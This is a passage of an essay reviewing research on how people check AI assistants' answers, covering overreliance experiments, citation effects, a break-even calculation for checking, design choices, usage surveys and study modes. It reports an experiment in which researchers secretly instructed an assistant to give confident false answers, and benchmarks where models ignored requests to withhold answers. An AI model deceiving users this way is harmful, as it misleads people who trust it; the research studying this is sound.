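Models have improved greatly since then, but users haven't necessarily become better at noticing the remaining errors. Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, tested what happens when an assistant that has been helpful starts giving wrong answers. Their 917 participants answered questions in three rounds, on the 2025 Louvre robbery (for example, what the thieves had dropped), the history of the Olympics and the loss of the Titan submersible.

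Every answer was in one of three videos on the participant's screen. The videos lasted less than a minute for some participants and one to five minutes for others. About two thirds of participants could also ask an assistant, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that had already processed the videos. For half of these people, the researchers secretly instructed the assistant to confidently give false but plausible answers in the last round.

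Most people without the assistant watched the part of the video that contained the answer, but many people with the assistant stopped doing so. For long videos, the share of answers people gave after asking the assistant and without opening a video rose from about 37 per cent in the first round to 59 per cent in the third, even among those whose assistant stayed honest. This saved time and did little harm while the assistant was right. When it began to give false answers, people who had not watched the relevant part were right only about 20 per cent of the time, about 30 percentage points lower than people who had skipped it and had no assistant.

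Participants who had watched the relevant part did only 5 to 9 points worse than similar people without an assistant. But they had chosen to watch, so they may have been more careful in general. The most worrying result for designers is that confidence barely changed, averaging around 4.5 out of 5 whether people had no assistant, a helpful one or a deceptive one.

A few people became suspicious, but participants who asked the assistant first usually didn't check its answer against the video, even when it was wrong nine times out of ten. According to the published counts, in the last round with short videos, they watched the part that would confirm or contradict the answer for 15 per cent of such questions when the assistant was helpful and 27 per cent when it was deceptive. With long videos, the figures were 14 and 20 per cent.

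This experiment doesn't measure how often people catch errors in everyday use. Møller and colleagues deliberately let participants build up trust over two rounds before the assistant switched to mostly false answers, which ordinary assistants don't suddenly do. The participants were also paid crowdworkers answering questions about videos, with little at stake if they were wrong. On the other hand, checking was about as easy as it could be. The source was reliable, was on the same screen and contained a definite answer, whereas someone checking a health tip has to find a good source first.

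Telling users to be more sceptical may also lead them to reject correct answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, found that people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Digital literacy helped people find the right answer when the chatbot misled them.

Researchers can measure this trade-off with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity) from how readily they accept any answer (response bias). A review table in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) includes an experiment that measured both, using a difficult quiz and a chatbot that mixed invented answers with correct ones. A warning that changes only response bias makes people reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.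 To benefit from checking, users need to get better at telling the two apart.

### When checking an assistant pays

A short calculation shows how much better. Suppose an assistant gives yes-or-no verdicts and is right with probability *a*. A user catches a share *c* of its errors, but also wrongly rejects a share *r* of its correct answers. Whenever she rejects a verdict, she adopts the opposite one. She ends up right in two situations, when the assistant is right and she accepts its answer, and when it is wrong and she catches the error. Her accuracy is therefore

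*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

If an assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, 100 of every 1,000 verdicts are wrong. A user who catches half of these errors catches 50, but if she also rejects 5 per cent of the 900 correct verdicts, she loses 45. Her checking gains her five correct verdicts overall, which raises her accuracy from 90 to 90.5 per cent.

Checking helps only if she rejects more wrong answers than correct ones, which requires *c*/*r* to be greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one. At 98 per cent, she must be more than 49 times as likely. The table shows how quickly the result changes.

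| Assistant is right | User catches errors | User rejects correct answers | Joint accuracy | Change from accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 5% | 83.8% | +8.8 points |
| 90% | 50% | 5% | 90.5% | +0.5 |
| 90% | 25% | 5% | 88.0% | −2.0 |
| 90% | 50% | 10% | 86.0% | −4.0 |
| 90% | 90% | 1% | 98.1% | +8.1 |
| 98% | 50% | 5% | 94.1% | −3.9 |

The 5 per cent figure for wrong rejections may be too low. People using Althea judged only about 84 per cent of claims correctly, although Althea itself got all ten right in its developers' later test. If its verdicts were as good during the experiment, users failed to follow about 16 per cent of correct verdicts. Someone who did the same with an assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time would be right only 85.6 per cent of the time, even if she caught all its errors, so she would do better to believe everything it told her.

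This is a strong argument against second-guessing an assistant on instinct, but a much weaker one against looking things up. Someone who opens a good source may catch far more errors and reject far fewer correct answers, as in the fifth row of the table. The classroom trials suggest that people can learn to do this, though most of the students still had a lot to learn.

The calculation also treats all claims alike, which makes checking look less useful than it is. Suppose half of a user's questions are easy and the assistant gets 98 per cent of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 82 per cent right, so the average is still 90 per cent. If she checks every answer, with the same catch rate of 50 per cent and rejection rate of 5 per cent, she again ends up at 90.5 per cent. If she checks only the answers to hard questions, she reaches about 92.5 per cent with half the effort.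 The audits give her some idea of which questions are hard, and she should be most careful with those about recent events, pictures and changing figures.

Other assumptions are harder to fix. The formula holds the user's abilities constant as the assistant improves, but the remaining errors may be subtler, and she may pay less attention after a long run of correct answers, as Møller and colleagues' participants did. The formula also leaves out the time that checking takes and gives every mistake the same weight, though a person might sensibly accept a small loss in overall accuracy to avoid one dangerous mistake about a medicine. Many claims are neither true nor false as stated, and for those, rejecting the assistant's verdict doesn't supply the right one.

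### How often help has to be available

A second calculation compares people who depend on an assistant with people who have learned to manage without one. Only one experiment, the test of Althea, has figures for both. People who got Althea's summaries judged 84.0 per cent of claims correctly with its help and 60.8 per cent of new claims without it. People who had practised alone judged 77.1 per cent of the new claims correctly.

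Let *h* be the share of claims for which the dependent person has help. Her average accuracy is 84.0*h* + 60.8(1 − *h*). Setting this equal to 77.1 gives

*h* = (77.1 − 60.8) / (84.0 − 60.8) = 16.3 / 23.2 ≈ 0.70.

Dependence therefore gives higher accuracy only if help is available for more than about 70 per cent of the claims she has to judge. Most people carry a phone, but an assistant helps only when someone consults it, and people see far more claims in a day than they would ever ask about. Many will judge a claim on the spot in conversation or while scrolling.

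The 70 per cent break-even point is very fragile, mainly because it relies on the 77.1 per cent score of the group that practised alone. The researchers did not assign people to that group at random, and practice may not be the reason for its high score. Churina and colleagues adjusted for the group's low return rate and got 63 to 67 per cent, which lowers the break-even point to somewhere between 9 and 27 per cent. If practice had no effect at all, people who practised would presumably score about the same as the control group, 61.4 per cent, and people who depended on the assistant would do better with help on as few as 3 per cent of claims.

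The 16.3-point difference is also uncertain because of chance, and a rough calculation from the published test gives a range of about 9 to 24 points. If the benefit of Althea's help stays at 23.2 points, the break-even point could be anywhere from 38 per cent to slightly above 100 per cent. Above 100 per cent, dependence would never be the better option.

The 84.0 per cent is also uncertain, because it comes from different claims, which professional fact-checkers had already investigated. If help brought users to only 80 per cent, the break-even point would rise to 85 per cent. An assistant's help may be worse than none for a fake picture on the day it appears, as the deliberately wrong search summaries were for participants in Bink and colleagues' study.

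The calculation also makes the odd assumption that the person who has practised never uses an assistant. If she uses one whenever it is available and benefits equally from it, she is at least as accurate as the dependent person however often help is available. Her advantage is 16.3(1 − *h*) points, or about eight points when help is available for half of all claims and less than two when it is available for nine in ten. On these figures, someone who nearly always asks a good assistant gains little average accuracy from being able to check claims alone. She would gain more if the same skill helped her recognise when the assistant was wrong, but the Althea experiment did not test that.

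## How the presentation of evidence affects checking

A user can catch an assistant's error only by comparing its answer with something else, such as her own knowledge or another source. Designers can try to encourage this by adding links, using a plainer tone, showing evidence before a verdict or asking users to judge a claim first. Researchers have tested most of these choices, but many of the experiments measured how much people trusted an answer rather than whether they judged the claim correctly, and more trust helps only when the answer is correct.

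### Links that few people open

Since 2024, Google has shown an AI-written summary above the results of many searches, with links to some of its sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a link in the summary in 1 per cent of visits to results pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without a summary.

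The summaries may not have caused that difference. Google showed them for 53 per cent of searches of ten words or more but 8 per cent of searches of one or two words, and people who type a full question may just want a quick fact. A later paper on the same data, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), acknowledges that the data cannot show cause and effect.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by running an experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 participants, chosen at random, the extension hid the summaries and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest used Google's chatbot. Over 95 per cent of people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

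On searches that would normally produce a summary, people for whom the extension hid it made 0.61 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.38 for people who could see it. The first group made no such click on 54 per cent of these searches, and the second on 72 per cent. On searches that didn't trigger a summary, the two groups behaved alike, as expected.

Almost all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page. When Google placed the summary lower down, hiding it made no difference to how often people clicked. This suggests that search engines could make an easy change by putting the sources first, although Google may use the lower position for different kinds of search. In a later article about the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the summaries drew only about 8 per cent of all clicks. People whose summaries were hidden were as satisfied with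 their searches as everyone else, but the experiment did not record whether either group found the right answers.

Most everyday searches don't involve checking a claim, and people might open more links when they have a reason to doubt. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that gave wrong answers to half of them, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. The chatbot linked to its sources, but those links made up only 1 per cent of the ordinary web pages that people visited. Many participants still checked, mostly using pages they found themselves, perhaps because a "Web Search" button sat right below the chatbot. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page on all six questions, and 63 never opened any.

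Searching outside the chat is what a lateral reader does, and it avoids relying on sources that the assistant picked. In this experiment, however, people who opened more web pages were no more accurate. That may be because the researchers deliberately wrote questions on which search results mislead. A more general problem is that people were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. The best predictor of checking was how little they trusted chatbots beforehand.

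### Links raise trust anyway

Links affect people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each short answer. Each person saw no citations, one or five. The citations led either to relevant websites or to ones taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though relevant ones raised it more. One citation raised trust as much as five.

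Participants checked the citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10 per cent. This is a generous count because it includes hovering the mouse over a citation to see its web address. Those who checked do seem to have noticed when the citations were wrong. After checking random citations, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations.

In a larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI answers to questions about subjects such as gun control and vaccines. References made people trust the answers more and feel more willing to share them, and it made no difference whether the references were valid, broken or invented. Random citations may be easier to spot than invented ones because their web addresses obviously belong to another subject, whereas an invented reference usually looks relevant.

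Links alone did not noticeably improve discernment in the three-country trial by Jaidka and colleagues. A designer who only adds links should expect people to believe the assistant more, whether or not it is right.

### Summaries and sources

An assistant could instead send people to the sources and let them work out the answer. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by the marketing professors Melumad and Yun, compares the two approaches in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Participants used either a chatbot or a web search to learn about a practical subject, such as gardening or avoiding scams, and then wrote advice about it.

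Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* reports that the chatbot users' advice was shorter, contained fewer facts and varied less from person to person. In one experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing where it came from. They found the chatbot users' advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

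Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* reports that web searchers gained deeper knowledge than chatbot users even in some experiments that gave both groups the same facts, so finding more information doesn't fully explain the difference. Melumad and Yun think searchers learn more deeply because they have to find sources and fit them together themselves.

Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, found what looks like the opposite. They had people read about a historical event, such as the Seattle general strike of 1919, and then tested them on the facts. In the first experiment, 193 people read either a ChatGPT summary or a blog post by experts. In the second, about 1,900 people read either ChatGPT summaries or Wikipedia articles that the researchers had edited to a similar length. In both experiments, readers of the AI text scored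 0.48 standard deviations higher, enough to move a typical reader from the 50th percentile to about the 68th.

ChatGPT had an unfair advantage in the first experiment because the researchers had given it the test questions and answers. In the second experiment, they used only questions that readers could answer from any of the texts, and ChatGPT's lead was just as large.

These results are compatible with Melumad and Yun's. Karell and colleagues gave everyone a finished text, so nobody had to search, and the AI texts had shorter sentences and were easier to read. Clear writing probably helps people remember facts for a few minutes, whereas searching gives them more to say about a subject. In Digital Watch's summary of Melumad and Yun's experiments, the chatbot users remembered less, but other accounts describe the advice people wrote, and writing advice is not a memory test.

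Neither team tested whether people could judge a new claim afterwards. Searching at least gives people some practice in finding sources, but the experiments by Aslett and colleagues show that it can go badly when they haven't been trained.

In *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, Ma, Yue and Li (2026) gave 96 students an AI assistant, web search or both. Students with both tried to cross-check most often (a rate of 78.1 per cent) and did best on a second, similar task. However, the researchers had told everyone to verify their answers, and the students kept their tools for the second task. The study therefore shows teachers that the combination works for students who are told to check, but not that students would check unprompted or had learned to manage without the tools.

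### A friendly tone and a button for checking

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) tested whether a conversational style makes people believe false information. The 477 participants each asked what they believed was a new health assistant one question from a list. It gave a false answer, for example that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People found the answer more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

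The experiment also included three ways of prompting people to check: a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button they had to click before continuing, and a button they could ignore. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that the icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer, and nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it.

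That rate is far higher than the rate for links in the other studies. A button for checking has an obvious purpose, while a small number at the end of a sentence is easy to ignore. But these participants asked only one question, and they might well have stopped clicking by the twentieth question. The assistant's answer was also always false, so a button that made people doubt everything would have seemed just as effective. Someone needs to repeat the experiment with an assistant that is usually right.

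*The Decision to Verify* did include correct answers. About half of its participants got a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, its warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it. The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth seems to make people more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it is right or wrong. It made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, which is unsurprising because half of the answers were right.

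Conversation may have a similar effect even without the emojis. Jaidka and colleagues describe a study in which 894 people in the United States and India got political information from either a chatbot or a static list with the same content. The chatbot users were more confident and thought they had learned more, but were worse at telling true claims from false ones. In the three-country trial, by contrast, the chatbot did slightly better than a written fact-check at first, perhaps because it had just corrected the claims people were rating.

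### Judging before the answer arrives

Another approach is to slow people down before they see the assistant's answer. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of doing this, which they called cognitive forcing functions. One had people make their own decision before an AI recommendation appeared. Ma and colleagues note that these methods can reduce overreliance, but that people find them more effortful. The 2021 experiment predates ChatGPT and did not involve checking claims.

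Recent tests with news claims are less encouraging. The guided version of Althea, which asked users what they thought as the evidence came in, had no advantage over a plain verdict. Participants in the month-long study by Rani and colleagues judged every item before discussing it, but the study cannot show whether this helped because it had no group that skipped the step. Participants usually gave up their wrong answers, so judging first at least did not make them stubborn.

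Asking first may also help because an assistant that knows what a user believes, and why, can respond to her actual mistake. Costello and colleagues' conversations with conspiracy believers started this way, though they found in a later experiment that evidence accounted for most of the persuasive effect.

A designer can go further and leave out the verdict. Abayomi Baiyere and three colleagues at Copenhagen Business School tried this with more than 1,000 people, according to *Can This New Way to Fight Misinformation Work?*, an article from Baiyere's own school, Smith School of Business. Participants judged 22 true and false news claims, either without help or with evidence the researchers had taken from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When the evidence was clear and relevant, people were six to seven percentage points better at telling true claims from false ones, even on political claims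 that went against their beliefs.

Weakly related evidence made people more doubtful. An assistant that pads its answers with loosely relevant sources could therefore lead users to abandon true beliefs.

The article presents evidence as an alternative to telling people what is false, but the experiment it describes compared evidence with no help, not with a verdict. Althea provided both evidence and a verdict, and its users were about 25 points more accurate than the control group. The claims and scoring were different, so the gap between 25 points and six or seven shows little, but it gives no reason to think that removing the verdict helps. A verdict without evidence does seem to have little effect, since a label alone did little to change belief in the experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories.

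Baiyere and colleagues also had some participants unscramble words about truth and deception before judging the claims. After this task, evidence that a program had collected became much more effective, even when it was weaker. Psychologists have struggled to repeat many older findings based on such puzzles, so developers would be wise to wait for a second study before copying the method. The school's article is also inconsistent about whether good evidence works without the puzzle.

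None of these experiments isolates the effect of order. To do that, researchers would have to give two groups the same evidence and verdict, put the verdict first for one group and last for the other, and retest both without AI. Trattner's proposed trial is close to this design.

### Both sides, and degrees of certainty

Caulfield tells students to ask for the evidence for and against a claim. This matters because one-sided answers can influence what people think. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages with AI summaries that favoured one side of an issue, and the participants' attitudes moved towards that side. Testing people on the facts might not reveal such a bias. Karell and colleagues also had ChatGPT write politically slanted histories, and people who read those still remembered more facts than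 people who read Wikipedia.

Evidence that two-sided answers make people more accurate is limited. *Harnessing AI to Address Misinformation on Cultivated Meat* (Ou, Ho and Wijaya) compared one-sided and two-sided corrections from chatbots with signs of high or low expertise. People found two-sided corrections more credible from the chatbot that seemed more expert. This result mainly concerns the appearance of expertise, and people can find a correction credible without getting better at judging claims.

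Presenting arguments for and against a claim in two columns can also make a settled question look open. To avoid this, an assistant has to recognise when the evidence is really divided, which Althea and similar systems did badly.

Showing a model's confidence has a similar difficulty. Ideally, it would raise trust in right answers and lower it in wrong ones. Li and Aral tested a common design that highlights text in green where the model's confidence is high and in orange where it is low. Both colors lowered people's trust in the answers, perhaps because any mention of confidence reminds people that the answer could be wrong.

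A general loss of trust is harmful when the assistant is good, because most of the answers that users then reject are likely to be right. Vague uncertainty can also make people more inclined to believe false claims, as happened in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues when ChatGPT was unsure about false headlines. Giving a specific reason for doubt would probably be better, for instance that a death toll comes from the first day's reports, because the user then knows what to look up. Li and Aral's coloured text gave no such reasons, so their result is not evidence against giving them.

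### One claim, three answers

Suppose a user pastes in a post claiming that Google's AI summaries have halved traffic to news sites. Many publishers blame the summaries for their losses, while Google maintains that the visits it still sends are of higher quality, and both sides have money at stake. The post's evidence might be a case like that of Business Insider, which lost 55 per cent of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*.

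A bare verdict of "Mostly false" would be defensible, but it would give the user nothing to check, and she might wrongly conclude that the summaries do not harm publishers.

If a reader asks an assistant to check a post saying that search summaries halve clicks, it might answer, "Mostly false. The summaries reduce clicks, but not by half," and give three links. She will probably trust the answer more because of the links and open none of them. If she opens only the Pew Research Center page, she will learn that people clicked on ordinary results in 8 per cent of visits with a summary and 15 per cent without. She could reasonably decide that the post was right and the assistant wrong.

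The third kind of answer names each source, explains who is behind it and suggests one check:

> The summaries do reduce visits to websites, but the evidence doesn't support "halved". The best study is a 2026 experiment by Agarwal and Sen, of the Indian School of Business and Carnegie Mellon University, who report no conflicts of interest. When a summary appeared, people clicked through to other sites 38 per cent less. Only about 42 per cent of searches had a summary, so clicks across all searches fell by roughly 16 per cent. The study covered websites in general, not just news. Publishers, who have a financial interest, report bigger losses, such as Business Insider's 55 per cent between 2022 and 2025. Checking when Google introduced the summaries would help test that example.

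The 16 per cent figure is a rough estimate from the experiment's averages. Searches without a summary led to about 0.63 clicks each. With summaries, the average across all searches is 0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.63, or about 0.525 clicks. Without them, it is 0.42 × 0.61 + 0.58 × 0.63, or about 0.622. The first average is about 16 per cent lower.

The suggested check takes a minute and requires no statistics. Google introduced the summaries in 2024, so they cannot have caused any loss of traffic at Business Insider in the two years before. The user can also check many other claims by asking whether the supposed cause came before the effect. She would have to do so without a reminder to show that she had learned the method.

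One drawback of this answer is its length, nearly twice the 67 words of the typical Google summary in Pew's data. Another is that the assistant chose the check, and a biased assistant could choose one that makes its own answer look good. A developer might reduce that risk by having the assistant sometimes ask the user what she would look up first.

### Ranking the choices

The table ranks the choices by how strong the evidence is that they help. None has yet taught people to check new claims.

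| Design choice | Does it improve accuracy now? | Does it teach checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific evidence alongside a verdict | Yes. Althea's users were about 25 points more accurate than the control group | No gain on new claims ten days later |
| Relevant evidence without a verdict | Yes, by six to seven points compared with no help | No test yet |
| User judges first | Possibly. It reduced overreliance in 2021, but Althea's guided version had no advantage over a plain verdict | No gain with Althea's guided version |
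| A button for checking | Possibly. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, people who clicked trusted a false answer less, but there were no true answers | No test yet |
| A plainer tone | Unclear. People trust false answers less, but may trust true ones less too | No test yet |
| Sources instead of a summary | Unclear. Searching led to better advice, while AI texts led to better recall | No test on new claims |
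| Both sides of the argument | Unclear. The experiments measured attitudes and credibility | No test yet |
| Evidence before the verdict | Unclear. No experiment has isolated the order | No test yet |
| Colour-coded confidence | Doubtful. It lowered trust whether confidence was high or low | No test yet |
| Links alone | Probably not. They raise trust in wrong answers as well as right ones | No gain a week later in the trial by Jaidka and colleagues |

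For users who want an accurate answer now, developers should design the assistant to give a verdict in a plain tone, with a few relevant pieces of evidence, and say who is behind each one. It should leave out loosely related sources, which are worse than none. If the assistant is unsure, it should say specifically why.

A developer who wants to teach users to check claims has no proven design to follow. Asking for the user's view first and suggesting one check are easy to add and seem worth trying. To test the suggested checks, the developer could give some users only a verdict and others an answer that suggests a check. Two weeks later, the developer could give everyone new claims to judge with a browser but no assistant. The pages they opened would show whether users who had seen suggested checks had started making their own.

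## Whether people and companies will choose an assistant that asks for effort

An assistant that taught people to check claims would have to compete with ordinary chatbots, which answer immediately and require no effort from the user.

### How many people ask

*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey from February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of American adults use chatbots and roughly four in ten use them to search for information. Many more see AI answers without opening a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 per cent come across these summaries at least sometimes. The company that runs the search engine decides how much effort the summaries ask of these people.

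Getting news from a chatbot is less common. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 15 per cent of Americans did so at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9 per cent a year earlier, while 65 per cent never did. Van Green (2026) found in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that only 8 per cent were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections in October, mainly to learn about candidates and check facts.

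The best international figures come from the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Across the markets surveyed, 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent in 2025. A third of those who use them for news ask whether a source is reliable, which suggests that about 3 per cent of everyone surveyed does this. The share who check claims with AI is probably higher, because the survey asked about news and would have missed many checks of health tips and adverts. Assessing sources ranked high among the uses in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where people trust the news less.

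In the same survey, 42 per cent of users said they turned to AI for news because they wanted more depth or explanation, and 39 per cent because it was faster than other sources. An assistant that made people do some checking might please the first group but would surely annoy the second. People who use chatbots for news today also tend to be unusually keen on news, so they may be more patient than those who start later.

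Many users say they already do some checking. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9 per cent of people used chatbots for news, and 4 per cent of people said they always or often clicked through to the original story. That is more than four in ten users, far more than researchers usually find when they record clicks, so people probably overstate how often they click, as the civics students overstated how often they checked sources. But they seem to know why they should. Chatbot users who clicked through were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source. And 57 per cent of Americans who ever get news from chatbots told Pew they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

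### What users say about doing the work

Bink and colleagues tested a search copilot that helped people find answers for themselves instead of giving them the answers. It did not clearly improve people's answers. Of the 92 people who had the copilot, 89 tried it, but this is weak evidence of demand because it sat beside the search results in a paid study, and many of them expected it to answer the question. Some asked it directly, learned that it would not answer, and stopped using it after that one exchange.

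Others stayed but resented it. One participant complained that it "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results", another wanted a setting to make it answer, and a third wanted it to do all the research and report back. But some people enjoyed the same behaviour. One said, "It asked me, rather than told me, so it felt like active learning." Another thought it would suit beginners with little search experience, although beginners are also the most likely to get stuck on its questions.

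One participant suggested a copilot that "sits in the background that you can call on". This seems the most practical of the proposals because people could take a lesson when they had time for one.

Users of Althea, the fact-checking assistant from Singapore, had similar disagreements. When Churina and colleagues interviewed people while designing it, one person found the amount of information "a bit intimidating", and another said that the full process took much longer than using Google. The researchers simplified the layout but could not remove the extra time. Interviewees also disliked checking claims without Althea, and many gave up within five minutes because they were tired or frustrated.

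In the later experiment, people who had to choose each check themselves did not report a noticeably heavier workload than people who received a summary. They rated the experience slightly less engaging, but that difference could be due to chance. So guided checking need not feel like a chore, at least for 15 minutes. A few participants shared the worry that prompted the research. A woman over 65 wrote, "I wouldn't want to become reliant on an AI for fact checking." A man who worked in the media wanted an assistant to fetch documents for him without offering opinions.

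None of these people had to choose, though. In both experiments, the researchers assigned participants to one version and paid them for their time, and the interviewees used Althea because a researcher walked them through it. A better test would put two buttons under every claim, one for a verdict and one for a guided check, and count how often people press each after the first week. I expect they would press the verdict button far more often, even those who had praised the guided version.

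### How much assistants teach already

Ordinary assistants may already teach a good deal. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, supplied the data and ran the analysis with a tool that hides individual conversations. The researchers, at Stanford University, chose the questions and drew the conclusions. They report that Claude actively taught in 67 per cent of the conversations they assessed.

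That figure leaves out the roughly 30 per cent of conversations in which the user was not trying to learn or understand anything. Claude taught in 117,544 conversations, or about 47 per cent of the total. Only 15 per cent of these were about academic work, while 18 per cent were about health and lifestyle and another 18 per cent about software, so Claude teaches many people outside their studies.

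The study's definition of teaching is broad, however, and includes simply explaining something.

| Claude's main way of teaching | Share of teaching conversations |
|---|---|
| A mixture of methods | 61.1% |
| Step-by-step instruction | 17.4% |
| Explanation | 12.8% |
| Examples, Socratic questions or analogies | 8.7% |

Conversations that relied mainly on Socratic questions therefore made up less than 9 per cent, although some of the mixed ones presumably included questions too. A clear explanation of why a photograph is fake would count as teaching, even if the user only read it. The study did not measure whether the user could then check the next photograph herself.

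The categories also need better testing. A smaller Claude model sorted the conversations, and at first it agreed with the researchers only 56 per cent of the time. They rewrote its instructions until it agreed with them completely, but they tested each category on just ten conversations, so it could still have made many mistakes on the other quarter of a million.

The study also found that people made more effort when more was at stake. Conversations about trivial, private tasks averaged 6.5 turns, compared with 12.4 for tasks such as legal documents, where a mistake could do serious harm. The share of people who used Claude's output unchanged was 21 per cent for the trivial tasks and 13 per cent for the high-stakes ones. This makes teaching harder, because beginners should practise on claims where a mistake does not matter much, and those are the claims they are least willing to spend time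 on.

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether assistants teach when asked to. They used AI models to write 500 questions for each of six kinds of behaviour that might help people stay in control of their lives, then gave the questions to 25 models. In the questions for one behaviour, "Encourage Learning", an imaginary student typically asks for guidance on a problem and tells the assistant not to give the answer.

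In one example, a student asked why a measure of how well her statistical model fits the data got worse as she added variables. One assistant asked her what the measure penalises and suggested adding some random variables to see what happened. It scored ten out of ten, while another that explained the penalty straight away scored zero.

The models averaged 33.5 per cent on this behaviour, the third lowest of the six averages. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 62.0 per cent, and GPT-5 scored 42.9 per cent. The typical response was a detailed explanation that ended with the answer, which the student had specifically asked not to be given.

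This result shows that models from 2025 often failed to hold back answers when a student wanted them to, which is a failure to follow instructions. It doesn't show that assistants refuse to teach people who want quick answers. Developers have released many models since, and this behaviour should be fairly easy to improve. The scores also depend on a strict marking scheme that deducted seven points out of ten for stating the answer, and the AI models that Sturgeon and colleagues compared as markers agreed less about learning than about some of the other behaviours.

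Another of their tests is closer to fact-checking. The imaginary user pasted in a dense paragraph containing one false statement, without making a specific request. The average score was 39.6 per cent, and models from most developers typically neither repeated the error nor pointed it out. A user who wants an assistant to warn her about false claims may need to ask it to.

### Study modes

The largest AI companies have dealt with the conflict between teaching and answering by offering both. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. In this mode, ChatGPT follows instructions to find out what the student knows, break the subject into steps, offer hints and test her understanding along the way. Anyone with an account, even a free one, could turn it on, and could turn it off mid-conversation. At launch, OpenAI gave parents and schools no way to keep it on.

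Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities in April 2025 and opened it to all Claude users that August. A version in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, leaves some of the code for the user to write. Google's Guided Learning, which came to Gemini in the same month, also works through a subject with questions and adds pictures, videos and quizzes.

Some evidence suggests that teaching of this kind can work under supervision. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the British tutoring company Eedi tested LearnLM, a family of Google models for teaching, on 165 pupils learning mathematics. Human tutors read every message before it went out and changed little or nothing in about three-quarters of them. Pupils who had this help solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 per cent for those who chatted with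 human tutors alone. But these pupils were in school, with an adult checking the AI's work, so the trial doesn't show how many people would switch on such a mode at home, or whether they would leave it on.

The modes are also meant mainly for people who have sat down to study. They might be a good way for a student to practise lateral reading. But someone on the bus who sees an alarming post about a vaccine will paste it into whatever chat window is open. She has no reason to think of herself as studying, so she will probably never use a mode with "study" or "learning" in its name.

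### What the companies tell their models

Outside these modes, an assistant's behaviour depends partly on written policies. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude should then just supply it. The constitution treats the case differently if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is bad for them.

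It also accepts that people must trust sources they can't check, such as doctors and encyclopedias, provided the sources are reliable and people would trust them less if they became unreliable. Hardwig would have agreed with most of this. But the second condition is hard to meet. In the experiment with videos of the Louvre robbery, most people kept trusting an assistant after it had begun to mislead them.

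OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, puts more emphasis on following instructions. In an example from the original 2024 version, a developer sets up a mathematics tutor that must not give pupils the full answer. If a pupil demands it anyway, the model should keep guiding the pupil, because the developer's instructions come first. Without such an instruction, the model should help with what the user asked for. A rule OpenAI added in October 2025 discourages emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but that is a different problem from forgetting how to check a claim.

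Under either policy, a user who pastes in a headline and asks whether it is true should normally get an answer. Both policies allow an assistant to teach, but someone has to ask for that first. A policy also describes only what a company intends, and the low scores for encouraging learning show that models can fall far short even of a direct request.

### Is it paternalistic to make people practise?

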